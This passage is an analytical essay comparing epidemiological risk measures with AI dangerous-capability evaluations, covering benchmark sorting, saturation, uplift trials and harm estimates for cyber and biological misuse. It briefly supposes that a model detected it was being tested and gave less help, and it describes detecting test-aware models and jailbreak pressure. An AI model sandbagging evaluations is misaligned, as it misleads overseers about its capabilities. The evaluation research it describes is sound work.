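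Davey Smith, Relton and Brennan (2016), in *Chance, choice and cause in cancer aetiology*, imagine that every adult in Lyon has to smoke 20 cigarettes a day for 50 years and nobody in Bristol may smoke at all. Because everyone in Lyon smokes, smoking cannot explain who there gets lung cancer, which is largely a matter of chance. Yet almost all of the extra cases in Lyon compared with Bristol were preventable.

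They also give a reason to think the luck is real. A person's two breasts, or two testicles, have the same genes and have been exposed to almost the same diet, smoking and pollution. If hidden differences in susceptibility explained who gets cancer, people with cancer on one side should very often get it on the other. Their risk on the other side is higher than average, but not dramatically so. Whether someone gets cancer may depend partly on which cell happens to acquire the wrong mutations. If so, even a perfect understanding of the causes would not produce an AUC of 1.

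Researchers don't know how much of the unexplained variation is chance, and the share probably differs between diseases. Merlo could be right that researchers will one day be able to predict how different people respond to cholesterol. That ability would be valuable because doctors could treat only the people who would benefit, but it would not reduce the number of cases that cholesterol causes now. The average effect across a population measures that number, whether cholesterol has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people.

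Waiting for better discrimination can also direct attention to the wrong causes. Pearce gives the example of obesity, where genes account for most of the variation between twins, who grow up in the same era and experience the same changes in diet and exercise. Obesity has increased much too quickly for genetic change to explain it. But a researcher who looked only for what separates obese people from thin people might still recommend studying genes, even if the decline of walking and physical work had caused the epidemic. Researchers have to compare different populations or periods to detect such causes.

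Merlo's point about the burden on people who would have stayed well is much harder to answer. In a hypothetical population of 10,000, a disease strikes 100 people a year, and two causes each account for 30 of the cases. One cause affects 1,000 people and the other affects 9,000. Both have a PAF of 30%, but the AUC is about 0.64 for the rarer cause and 0.52 for the more common one. If a drug completely blocked the effect of either cause, doctors would have to treat 33 people exposed to the rarer cause to prevent one case, but 300 people exposed to the more common one.

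This difference could be decisive if the drug is dangerous. Rose described a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved. Its fatal complications occurred in only about one person in 1,000 each year. At that rate, treating everyone exposed to the rarer cause would kill one person a year, and treating everyone exposed to the more common cause would kill nine. The PAF is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The AUC at least differs in the right direction, but the number of people treated per case prevented is a more direct measure.

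Rose distinguished between two kinds of mass prevention. Removing an unnatural exposure, such as cigarette smoke or polluted air, carries some presumption of safety. Giving everybody a drug does not, so its advocates must provide good evidence that it is safe. Merlo and his co-authors draw a similar line between lifestyle advice and drugs, so they disagree with Rose less than their criticism of risk factors suggests.

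The remaining dispute is largely about how harmful and expensive the intervention is. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, a study of genetic risk scores, describes blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as causes of heart disease that predict it poorly, but argues for offering safe, inexpensive preventive drugs to more people. In 1997, British doctors could prescribe statins to healthy people whose ten-year risk of coronary disease was at least 30%. By 2016, the threshold was a 10% risk of coronary disease or stroke. Statins had become cheaper, so it was easier to justify treating many people who would never have had a heart attack. Net benefit makes this trade-off explicit by subtracting the harm and expense of such false alarms from the value of the correct ones.

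Even a cheap and harmless measure raises a question of fairness if it is compulsory. Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, gives compulsory seatbelts, a "fat tax" and mass immunisation as examples of measures that do a lot for the community but little for each individual. Calculating a PAF cannot settle how much inconvenience it is reasonable to impose on people who will probably gain nothing.

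A high PAF also doesn't mean that a cause is easy to remove. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that attributable fractions are easily misused to compile a league table of preventable causes, because they contain no information about the technical, economic or ethical obstacles to prevention. They indicate a cause's impact, which is only one of the things a health department needs to know to decide where to spend its money.

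Marmot gives an example that makes the choice between the measures fairly simple. Children fall ill more often in villages with dirty water. Within such a village, children whose families boil their water may be healthier than the rest. A health worker who can visit only 20 families needs to tell which families are at higher risk, and would also want to know how much each would benefit from advice about boiling water. An engineer deciding whether to build a clean water supply needs to know how many illnesses the dirty water causes and how many the new supply would prevent, but doesn't need to predict which children will fall ill.

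## What does it show when a capability evaluation sorts models well?

A doctor can check a heart-disease score by following patients for ten years and counting who fell ill. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so when people say that a dangerous-capability evaluation sorts models well, they usually mean something weaker. They may mean that a second run would give the same order, or that the order agrees with another they trust, such as experts' ratings. They may also mean that the scores predict which models contribute to harm, and only this last claim resembles the AUCs for heart disease.

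Reliability is the easiest property for an evaluation to achieve, but it means little on its own, since ranking models by the length of their names would also give the same order every time.

### Separating one model from another

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On its 408 chemistry questions, GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77% and Beam 62.4%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for a similar score. The test therefore separates Beam from the other three models, but the gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is only about five questions and could easily be luck.

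A change in how testers run a test can also reverse a close ranking. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, so the two swapped places. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

Item response theory, which comes from human exams, examines the separate questions instead of the total score. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

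P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a higher a makes the chance change more sharply around that point. Take a weak model with an ability of −1, a strong one with an ability of 1, and a question of difficulty 0. If a is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. If a is 2, they are 12% and 88%, so the answer says much more about which model is which. But a question of difficulty 4 would be useless for comparing these two models even with an a of 2, because both would almost always fail it.

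*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 192 models and eight tests of safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Within every test, the questions' discrimination varied about tenfold. The estimates were unreliable because 192 test-takers is a small number by the standards of human exams. When the researchers split the models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on one test, and 38% on another. Statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Most dangerous-capability evaluations cover far fewer than 192 models.

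A question's discrimination may also depend on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a question's discrimination in one language and in another. The paper attributes this to how each version is phrased, although noisy estimates would also lower the correlation.

Choosing questions for their discrimination can also remove the ones that reveal what the test was meant to find. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the two-parameter formula assumes that a model with higher overall ability is more likely to succeed on every question. Suppose a mediocre model has learned one dangerous laboratory technique that better models lack. A question about that technique would appear to discriminate badly, so a test designer might throw it out.

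### Agreeing with another order

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 commercial models the same 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Five of those models are enough to show how people measure agreement between two rankings.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
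| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% |

If we leave out GPT-3.5 Turbo for now, the other four models make six pairs. In four of them, the same model is better in both biology and chemistry. The two subjects give different orders for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The pairwise agreement is therefore 67%, compared with 50% by chance. The AUC counts pairs in the same way, but its reference is a yes or no instead of an order.

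Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. It would be 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Adding GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that ranks last in both subjects, raises the pairwise agreement to 80% and the rank correlation to 0.7. The tests are no better, and they still disagree about the same two pairs of modern models. Models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test, an effect that the research organisation Epoch AI warns of in its own data. A high correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models it includes.

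There is often no common ranking of models to compare with. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that researchers rarely knew how one company's model would perform on another company's biological evaluations, except for public tests that most leading models had already mastered.

### Predicting which models contribute to harm

Suppose investigators know of harmful use of two out of ten models. Calculating the AUC means comparing each of those two with each of the other eight, which makes only 16 pairs. If the two rank first and sixth on a test, the first outscores all eight of the others and the sixth outscores four, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. If investigators then discover that they were wrong about the sixth-placed model, the AUC rises to 1. With only 16 pairs, even a test that ranks models at random has about a 9% chance of an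 AUC of 0.875 or more.

Counting 16 pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Several of the ten models might be versions of one another, with similar training, safeguards and users. Jin and colleagues' 12 models, for instance, belong to only four families.

Harm depends on many things besides capability. The model that scores highest on a test might have no recorded harms because only vetted organisations can use it, while criminals use a weaker model that is free. Developers that look harder for misuse will also find more of it. Researchers could in principle adjust for numbers of users and for safeguards, as epidemiologists adjust for age, but two cases are far too few.

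Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group saw attacks drop suddenly that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology, and their data end before today's much stronger models. Still, a test of email writing would have been a poor guide to harm in those years, however well it sorted models.

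Biological evaluations have the same gap. A working group that includes developers and testers from several countries is trying to establish what conclusions different evaluations can support. NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes in its overview of the project, "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk."

Ho and Berg distinguish between low and high scores. A model that does badly on biological tests probably adds little to the danger, but one that does well may or may not help anyone make a weapon, because the tests leave out laboratories, materials and manual skill. A test could therefore be quite good at ruling models out but poor at showing which of the rest add to the danger. Finding out whether a high-scoring model would help a real person requires uplift trials.

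### Do hazardous-knowledge tests mostly measure general capability?

A model that knows a lot of chemistry will know some dangerous chemistry. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly general capability correlates with dangerous knowledge. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and extracted the component that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). This gave each model a general capability score, which they compared with its WMDP score.

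The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues report them as negative because they count hazardous knowledge as a safety failure.) Correlations with the computing used to train the models were about as high. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and this spread must have helped raise the correlations, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the table above.

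They were mainly concerned about "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They considered WMDP fairly immune to this because a more capable model looks less safe on it. The correlations matter more for someone who hopes that a test of chemical-weapons knowledge will rank models differently from a test of school mathematics.

Later work on ordinary benchmarks has also found that one factor dominates. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that all 28 pairs of its eight benchmarks correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Within this overall pattern, it also finds that tests of advanced reasoning form one group and tests of carrying out procedures form another. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers only frontier models, a single component still explains 79% of the variation. Epoch AI found a median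 rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Jin and colleagues supply more direct evidence than these tests, which do not measure dangerous knowledge. Only 304 of their 3,773 questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the ordinary science that someone would need first. The 12 models rank in almost the same order on the hazard questions as on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. The two orders differ mainly near the top. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro replaces GPT-5.5 in first place, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

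So hazardous-knowledge tests seem to largely re-measure general capability, at least when the models differ widely. General capability is much like age in the heart-disease studies. Blood pressure is a major cause of heart disease, but it only slightly improved predictions that already took account of age. Similarly, a hazardous-knowledge score could add almost nothing to a prediction based on general capability, even if the knowledge were an important cause of harm.

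Knowing a person's age or a model's general capability also gives little guidance on what to change. Unlike age, capability can be reduced, but developers who built less capable models would lose the benefits along with the dangers. Removing one kind of knowledge is a narrower option. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a technique that lowered a model's WMDP scores while largely preserving its general abilities. WMDP scores and general ability can therefore change separately within a single model, even though they rise together from one model to the next, just as a doctor can lower a 70-year-old's blood pressure without making the patient younger. The lower scores do not prove that the knowledge is permanently gone.

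Safeguards follow general capability much less closely. In Ren and colleagues' data, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) correlated with general capability at only −0.28 to −0.43. A tester who already knows how capable a model is overall will probably learn more from testing its safeguards than from giving it another exam.

### When every leading model passes

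Saturation is usually described as a defect of a test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it as the loss of reliable separation among the top models as they approach the highest scores anyone has achieved. Their index is

exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²),

where the gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores. An index near 1 means that the test can no longer tell those five models apart. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

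The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is rough, because it depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop enormous tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a test with 400 questions. Treating it as a test of 20 questions gives an index of 0.86, but using all 400 gives 0.05. Both methods rank benchmarks similarly from most to least saturated, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category.

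Benchmarks with more questions held up better, as did several written by experts. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

When only one model can do something dangerous, a test for that capability separates that model from all the others, and the model's developer can restrict access. Once every leading model can do it, the test is saturated and no longer separates them, but would-be attackers have many more places to get help. Similarly, the AUC for access fell as access spread among the 1,000 would-be attackers. A government that ranked its tests by how well they sorted current models would tend to lose interest in a capability as it spread.

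A saturated test does not necessarily identify a serious danger. The questions may have been too easy, or the answers may already have been in textbooks. Akhtar and colleagues likewise distinguish real mastery of a task from a test that can no longer separate models by ability.

A test can also stop separating models long before they reach 100%. On the updated virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, close to the 0.59 and 0.55 of its two predecessors, while the average for human experts is 0.22. The test barely separates these three models, but it still shows that all of them score far above the expert average. In another test, a model runs an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people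 being influenced were simulated.

A test also isn't worth keeping just because models can still improve on it. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so the test could go on sorting models for some time, but Anthropic objects that a high score may not mean the designs would work.

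### Why FUSE keeps three results apart

Jin and colleagues went further than testing knowledge. They divided the path from a model to a misuse into three stages and measured each for the same 12 models:

- **Knowledge** is the model's ability on the four-choice questions, estimated by item response theory.
- **Defence** is how well the model holds out when another AI presses it for dangerous information over five rounds, changing its approach after each reply. It runs from 0 to 100.
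- **Harm** consists of two numbers: how often the model withholds an answer to 200 risky open-ended questions, and how usable its answers are, from 0 to 100, when it does reply.

"Harm" here refers to the content of an answer, and the study does not measure any harm in the world.

The models' ranking often changed from one stage to the next. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 had nearly the same average knowledge score, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 for defence and DeepSeek V3 scored 60.2. Much of that gap came from Opus 4's blank replies, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter outside the model and count as successful refusals. In the scenarios where Opus 4 gave at least one visible reply, its defence score was 72.8.

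Across all 12 models, the correlation between knowledge and defence was 0.56, and the correlation between defence and the usability of answers was 0.33. These estimates are rough because there were so few models. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.88, so the stages are likely distinct, but the study doesn't prove it.

Jin and colleagues decline to combine the results into one score. A knowledge score alone would overstate the danger of a model that has extensive knowledge but refuses to share it, while a defence score alone would understate the danger of a model whose defences rarely fail but which gives excellent instructions when they do. They also say that the results are in different units, so their sum would be meaningless.

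Results for different stages of AI misuse are better kept separate because there are no records from which to work out how much weight each stage should get, so any weights would be guesses. The difference in units is a weaker reason. Doctors combine age, blood pressure and cholesterol into one risk of heart disease, even though each is measured in different units, because they can use records of who fell ill to set the weights.

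They calculate one combined figure, which they call expected harm, by multiplying the share of questions a model answers by the average usability of its answers. It does not take attackers or victims into account. By this figure, Claude Opus 4.8 looks safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 63.9 against 69.6, because it withheld 18% of its answers, nearly all of them as blank replies. If an attacker could get round the filter that produced the blank replies, the figure for Opus 4.8 would rise to 77.2, and it would look less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

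Their scoring also illustrates the difference between discrimination and calibration. An AI judge graded the defence and harm tests, and three human experts graded a sample. The judge's ranking correlated fairly well with the experts' for defence (0.78) and less well for harm (0.63). But the judge's scores were 24 points higher than the experts' for defence and 18 points higher for harm, so Jin and colleagues use the scores only to compare models.

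Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety tests in general. Models that did well on two major tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refuses almost everything can score well on an average of such tests.

### What good sorting is useful for

Sorting is still useful, because many practical questions are about how models rank. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of biological test scores that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. It runs the tests under identical conditions, so a rise in scores is more likely to reflect a change in the models than in the testing. The dashboard also makes it easier to see when a test has saturated. Epoch AI's general index deals with saturation by placing many benchmarks on one scale. When models outgrow the easier tests, Epoch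 AI can rely on the harder ones and still compare models from different years.

Tracking progress this way helps people notice a jump. The correlation with general capability helps here because it gives testers an expected score. If a new model did much better in virology than testers would expect from its general capability, they would have a reason to ask what was in its training data, even if they did not know how much harm might follow.

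Questions that sort models well also make frequent testing practical. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the results of several safety benchmarks with about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Developers could run such short tests throughout training instead of only before release. The same statistics can help detect a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. When the researchers told models to be extra cautious on only some of the questions, they detected at least 80% of these models from their unusual pattern of answers, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. Caution on every question was much harder to detect without earlier results for the same model.

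Comparing safeguards is perhaps the most useful application, because a developer can act directly on the result. If one version of a filter stops more attempts than another on the same model, without refusing more harmless requests, it is probably the better filter. But the test still has to measure the right thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark on which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how dangerous its protein sequences would be. Ranking models by how often they refused would have been easy, but could have favoured the wrong ones.

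## How does a test score become an estimate of harm?

To turn a model's test score into an estimate of harm, an analyst has to estimate how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success, how many attacks people will attempt, and how much damage each successful attack will do. The analyst must then repeat the calculation for a world without AI, since much of the harm would have happened anyway.

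### Expected harm with and without AI

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with AI and the world without it,

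added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀),

summed over all kinds of attack. The added harm is an attributable burden, and dividing it by the total harm with AI gives a PAF.

They illustrate the method with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. One example is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year and that half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that public access to the model would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed. Those attacks would add $12 billion, so AI would account for 11% of the new total.

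The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate in AISI's simulated corporate network, where it completed all 32 steps of the attack in six of ten attempts. Treating this as the success rate against real companies is a large assumption, because the simulated network has no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the probability by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the $12 billion estimate to $1.7 billion.

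They repeat the calculation for ten kinds of attack, using a baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime. The last column below follows from their totals.

| Full attacks completed in AISI's test | Harm added by AI, per year | Share of all cyber harm attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion | 9% |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion | 10% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion | 12% |

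The test separates these models clearly, but the difference between the lowest and highest scores changes the PAF by only three percentage points. Most of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and other low-skill crime, and the test score doesn't affect that part of the calculation. Three percentage points is still $18 billion a year, which would easily justify a test if the figures were right.

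In this calculation, access to the model matters far more than its score. The same model would add $136 billion a year in harm if anyone could download it, $39 billion if the public could use it only behind safety filters, and $0.3 billion if the developer gave access only to vetted customers. These figures are also guesses, since Anterola and colleagues chose the effect of each kind of access and call all their values illustrative.

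The baseline is also very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm ranges from $14 billion to $136 billion, even if every other assumption is correct. The PAF stays at 12% because the added harm is proportional to the baseline.

The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. But the estimate could also be much too low, because it assumes AI adds a modest percentage to the existing number of attacks. If AI agents can attack on their own, one criminal could launch far more attacks than a person could manage alone, and N would depend mainly on the agents.

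Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. In cybercrime, researchers can compare an estimate with records of break-ins and losses, and correct it if it is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no frequencies of attempts, success or harm to compare with an estimate. Experts can still give probabilities, but past events cannot show whether those probabilities are right.

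There is also no biological equivalent of AISI's simulated network. Anterola and colleagues found no test that left models room to improve, had been validated by outsiders, and covered the whole path to an attack. Trials in which experts work with a model came closest, but only Anthropic was running them, and other researchers could not repeat them.

### Measuring uplift with and without a model

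The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to two groups, give one group a model, and compare how well the groups do. The control group can still use the internet and other ordinary tools. Random assignment prevents confounding by skill or determination, which would spoil a comparison between real criminals who used a model and those who didn't.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and AI accomplish something together or people simply copy out the AI's answer. They measure uplift with a ratio,

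U = performance with AI / performance without AI.

If performance is the share of people who succeed, U is a relative risk, and AI accounts for (U − 1) / U of the AI group's successes. But many trials measure performance in points for a written plan, and a plan with twice as many points is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, the control group may have no successes by chance. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would have no successes about 82% of the time.

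Small trials were common among the published studies in one review. Four of the review's nine sets of results had no stated sample size, and four had no uplift figure. Only one study had publicly released data. Results for the same model could also vary a lot between trials. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one trial on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons and 1.5 in a later one, and only the first was statistically significant.

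Since then, researchers have run several larger trials. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran to find out.

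The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

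With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI would account for 30% of the AI group's successes at 1.42 and 62% at 2.62. At 0.74, it would have reduced the number of successes.

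Reading "no significant difference" as "no uplift" is an easy mistake to make, and a serious one in this field. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would worry them, such as a fivefold uplift, and test whether they can rule it out. By that standard, the Active Site trial is fairly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a twofold uplift, and today's models are much more capable.

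The results were very different when novices worked on a computer instead of in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 had a scientific background and each worked under one condition. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

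Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Developers use several of these tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to score models. A novice can improve greatly on them by passing on the model's answer, so the uplift mostly reflects the model's own score. In a laboratory task, the novice must also carry out the answer, which probably explains much of the gap between the fourfold uplift on these tests and the uncertain 1.4-fold uplift in the laboratory.

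In a cybersecurity trial, the estimates of uplift from AI were mostly not statistically significant, although a large uplift might seem more likely in cybersecurity because the work happens on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the think tank RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three complete attacks, half of them with AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills.

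An increase in percentage points is useful for calculating expected harm because each point means one more success per 100 attempts. Going from 2% to 20% is a tenfold uplift and going from 60% to 78% is a 1.3-fold uplift, but both add 18 successes per 100 attempts, so a ratio can't be used for this calculation without the starting rate. The PAF would be 90% in the first case and 23% in the second.

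In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If real beginners react the same way, AI might also increase the number of attempts, because some people who would have given up might become attackers. None of these trials can measure this effect, because the researchers recruited the participants and told them what to attempt.

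*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a newer trial of penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). The researchers put the 40 participants into matched pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with an AI agent. When the agent worked alone, it failed to get a foothold on any machine inside the network. In this setting the AI needed a person for the deeper part of the attack, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests, where models often did better without one.

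Large trials take months, and developers release new models much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from test scores with a regression,

U = β₁ × score 1 + β₂ × score 2 + …,

and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. Test designers would then have a reason to create tests that predict uplift, and not only ones that sort models. But there are far too few comparable trials to estimate the coefficients at present. Scores on different tests also rise together with general capability, so it would be hard to tell which ones matter.

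The little evidence available suggests that a higher score does not guarantee more uplift. Anterola and colleagues give approximate scores of 35%, 38% and 42% on the Virology Capabilities Test for Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. In Anthropic's own trials, uplift rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

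### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Trials can't supply every term in the formula, so researchers ask experts to estimate the rest. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to connect test results directly to probabilities. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

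For each task, the experts imagined that it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating and deploying malware on a large company's systems. They wrote down their estimates individually, discussed them, and revised them. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, so the experts did not have to agree. The researchers then combined the estimates mathematically.

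The researchers gave the experts professional forecasters' estimate of the chance of success without a model, which was 25%. The experts estimated that the chance was 30% to 35% with the models of the time and would be 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. By the second estimate, AI would account for 38% to 62% of the successes at this step of the attack, but only among criminals who had already completed the earlier steps and could get the model to cooperate.

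These numbers rest on very few opinions. Seven experts completed the exercise, with about 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. Anterola and colleagues put the top score on Cybench at about 93%, so the pilot's most worrying condition has nearly been met. However, nobody has measured whether malware now succeeds 40% to 65% of the time.

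Later that year, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cyber risk covering attackers from criminals to states. Each risk model includes the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The researchers used threat reports and past cases to set baseline values for attackers who made little or no use of AI, and an expert reviewed each risk model. The researchers then estimated how each value would change with an AI model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, another cybersecurity test.

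For one of the nine scenarios, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Doing this for every scenario would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers also experimented with using language models to play the experts. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range of uncertainty and calculates the resulting harm, giving a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

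The models of 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in both tests. AI did not consistently help either low-skill or high-skill attackers more, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Harm is hard to estimate from test scores alone because the number of attackers and the damage per attack also affected the estimates, along with the chance of success.

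Those other quantities were also the hardest to estimate, and the human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans', but predicted smaller increases in the other quantities, and so less total harm. They also expressed less uncertainty, but nobody knows the true values, so this may only mean that the language models had similar habits. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The exercise is more useful for finding out which assumptions people disagree about.

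### Two biological forecasts as attributable fractions

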